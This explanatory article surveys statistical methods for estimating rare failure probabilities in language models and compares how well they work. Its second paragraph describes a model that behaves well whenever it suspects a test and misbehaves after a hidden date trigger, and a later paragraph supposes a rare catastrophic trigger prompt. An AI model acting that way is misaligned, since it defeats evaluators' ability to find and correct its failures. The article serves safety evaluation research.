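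The best method that needed no failing example was quadratic logit decomposition. It splits the model's final internal state in each run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. A hundred thousand runs give ten billion combinations, some of which may produce the rare token even if no actual run did. The method assumes the two parts vary independently.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the general case for such methods. The Center is concerned about a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so that testers never find an input that makes it fail. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could forge newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies. Someone who could read the model's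 internal workings might instead find the date check and calculate how often it would trigger.

An example from cryptography shows that it is possible in principle to estimate the probability of a failure without finding one. Suppose a program fails only when a scrambled version of its input starts with 40 zeros in binary. Finding such an input takes about a trillion attempts, but anyone who reads the program can see that the probability is about 2⁻⁴⁰.

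For neural networks, the calculation needs assumptions about how internal features combine. In the Center's example, a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, each with probability 1/100, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent. But if the same unusual inputs activate all 20, the true probability could be as high as 1/100. The Center argues that rough estimates would still be useful, because a model that deliberately seeks to cause harm would fail far more often than one that could cause harm only by accident.

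The Center has acknowledged that its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments. In Wu and Hilton's comparison, two forms of importance sampling performed best, followed by the quadratic method, while direct sampling and a simpler method based on the normal distribution performed worst. The Center has since moved to studying simpler networks with random parameters, hoping to show that an algorithm using a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling.

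### How to score an estimate

Wu and Hilton's ranking depends partly on how they scored the methods. They used the Itakura–Saito loss, which becomes infinite if a method estimates a probability of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a tester in practice doesn't know the true probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. The quadratic method never gave zero but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

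They propose a score that stays finite. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the loss is the integral from q to p of

(t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt,

where the small number ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. With α = 1.5, after an adjustment for the size of q, being ten times too high is about as bad as being ten times too low. With α = 2, an estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4 and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7.

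Depending on α, a guaranteed upper limit on the failure probability can have a lower loss than a more accurate estimate. After 100,000 runs without a failure, the limit is 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the true probability is 10⁻⁷, this limit is 300 times too high, but its loss with α = 2 is 4.7, which is lower than the loss for an estimate that is ten times too low.

Parulekar and Liu also developed an estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If each of eight steps towards failure has probability 1/10 given the previous one, the failure has probability 10⁻⁸. They applied this to the model's internal states, drawn from a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs. With the symmetric score, their method beat the quadratic method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With a strong penalty for underestimates, the quadratic method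 did better because its errors were overestimates. The new method sometimes greatly underestimated the probability of failure when the fitted distribution was wrong in the tail.

The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it gives | What the tester must assume about unseen failures | Probabilities reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial bound, 1,000 tokens | guaranteed upper limit | nothing | 0.038, or 380,000 times 10⁻⁷ |
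| Tree search, Nazeri and colleagues | guaranteed lower limit | nothing | up to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, or 13 times 10⁻⁷ |
| Unsafe version, Angell and colleagues | estimate | the unsafe version fails in the same ways | about 10⁻⁴, or 1,000 times 10⁻⁷ |
| Weighted ensemble, Liu and colleagues | estimate | the copied responses lead to the failures that matter | about 10⁻⁵, or 100 times 10⁻⁷ |
| Quadratic method, Wu and Hilton | estimate | two parts of the internal state are independent | 10⁻⁹, for single tokens in tiny models |
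| Multilevel splitting, Parulekar and Liu | estimate | the fitted distribution is right in the tail | 10⁻⁹, for single tokens in tiny models |

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Another approach uses a small test to predict the worst failure in a large deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimate, for each test prompt, the probability that the model responds with a particular harmful behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

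The trend is a power law relating the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability to the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of e⁻¹⁶, about 10⁻⁷, and the worst of 1,000 has e⁻¹², about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, so the method predicts that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of a million would then have a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.6%.

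Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast is sensitive to which prompts are in the test, and that the test may be too small to show the extreme tail. The method also assumes that the worst prompts in deployment follow the same trend as the test prompts. If one prompt in ten million contains a trigger that always causes a catastrophe, the overall probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁷ per prompt, but a test of 1,000 prompts will miss the trigger 99.99% of the time, and the other prompts provide no information about it.

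Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the worst risk on unseen prompts. But they split one set of 7,725 rewordings at random, so the unseen prompts came from the same source as the test prompts and were only 2.3 times as numerous.

*Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) tested how much extrapolation, in general, reduces the number of samples needed. Direct sampling needs about 480/p samples to estimate a probability p to within 10% at 95% confidence, or 4.8 billion samples when p is 10⁻⁷. Far fewer are enough if the tester knows what type of distribution the data follow, such as a normal distribution.

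Extreme value theory assumes less. For many heavy-tailed quantities, values above a high threshold approximately follow a curve from one family, the generalized Pareto distribution. Even when the data followed such a curve exactly, estimating probabilities of about 10⁻⁶ or higher took more samples by fitting the curve than by direct sampling. When the data followed a slightly different curve, the fitted estimate of a probability near 10⁻⁶ was still off by more than 10% after a billion samples, about twice as many as direct sampling needs.

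These results show how much the assumed shape of the tail matters. Ahn and colleagues fitted a normal distribution and a generalized Pareto distribution to the same data, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. The normal distribution gave a probability of 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ for a value above 16.3, and the generalized Pareto distribution gave one about 1,000 times higher. The results don't directly refute the forecasts for language models, which assume a different type of tail and don't aim for 10% accuracy.
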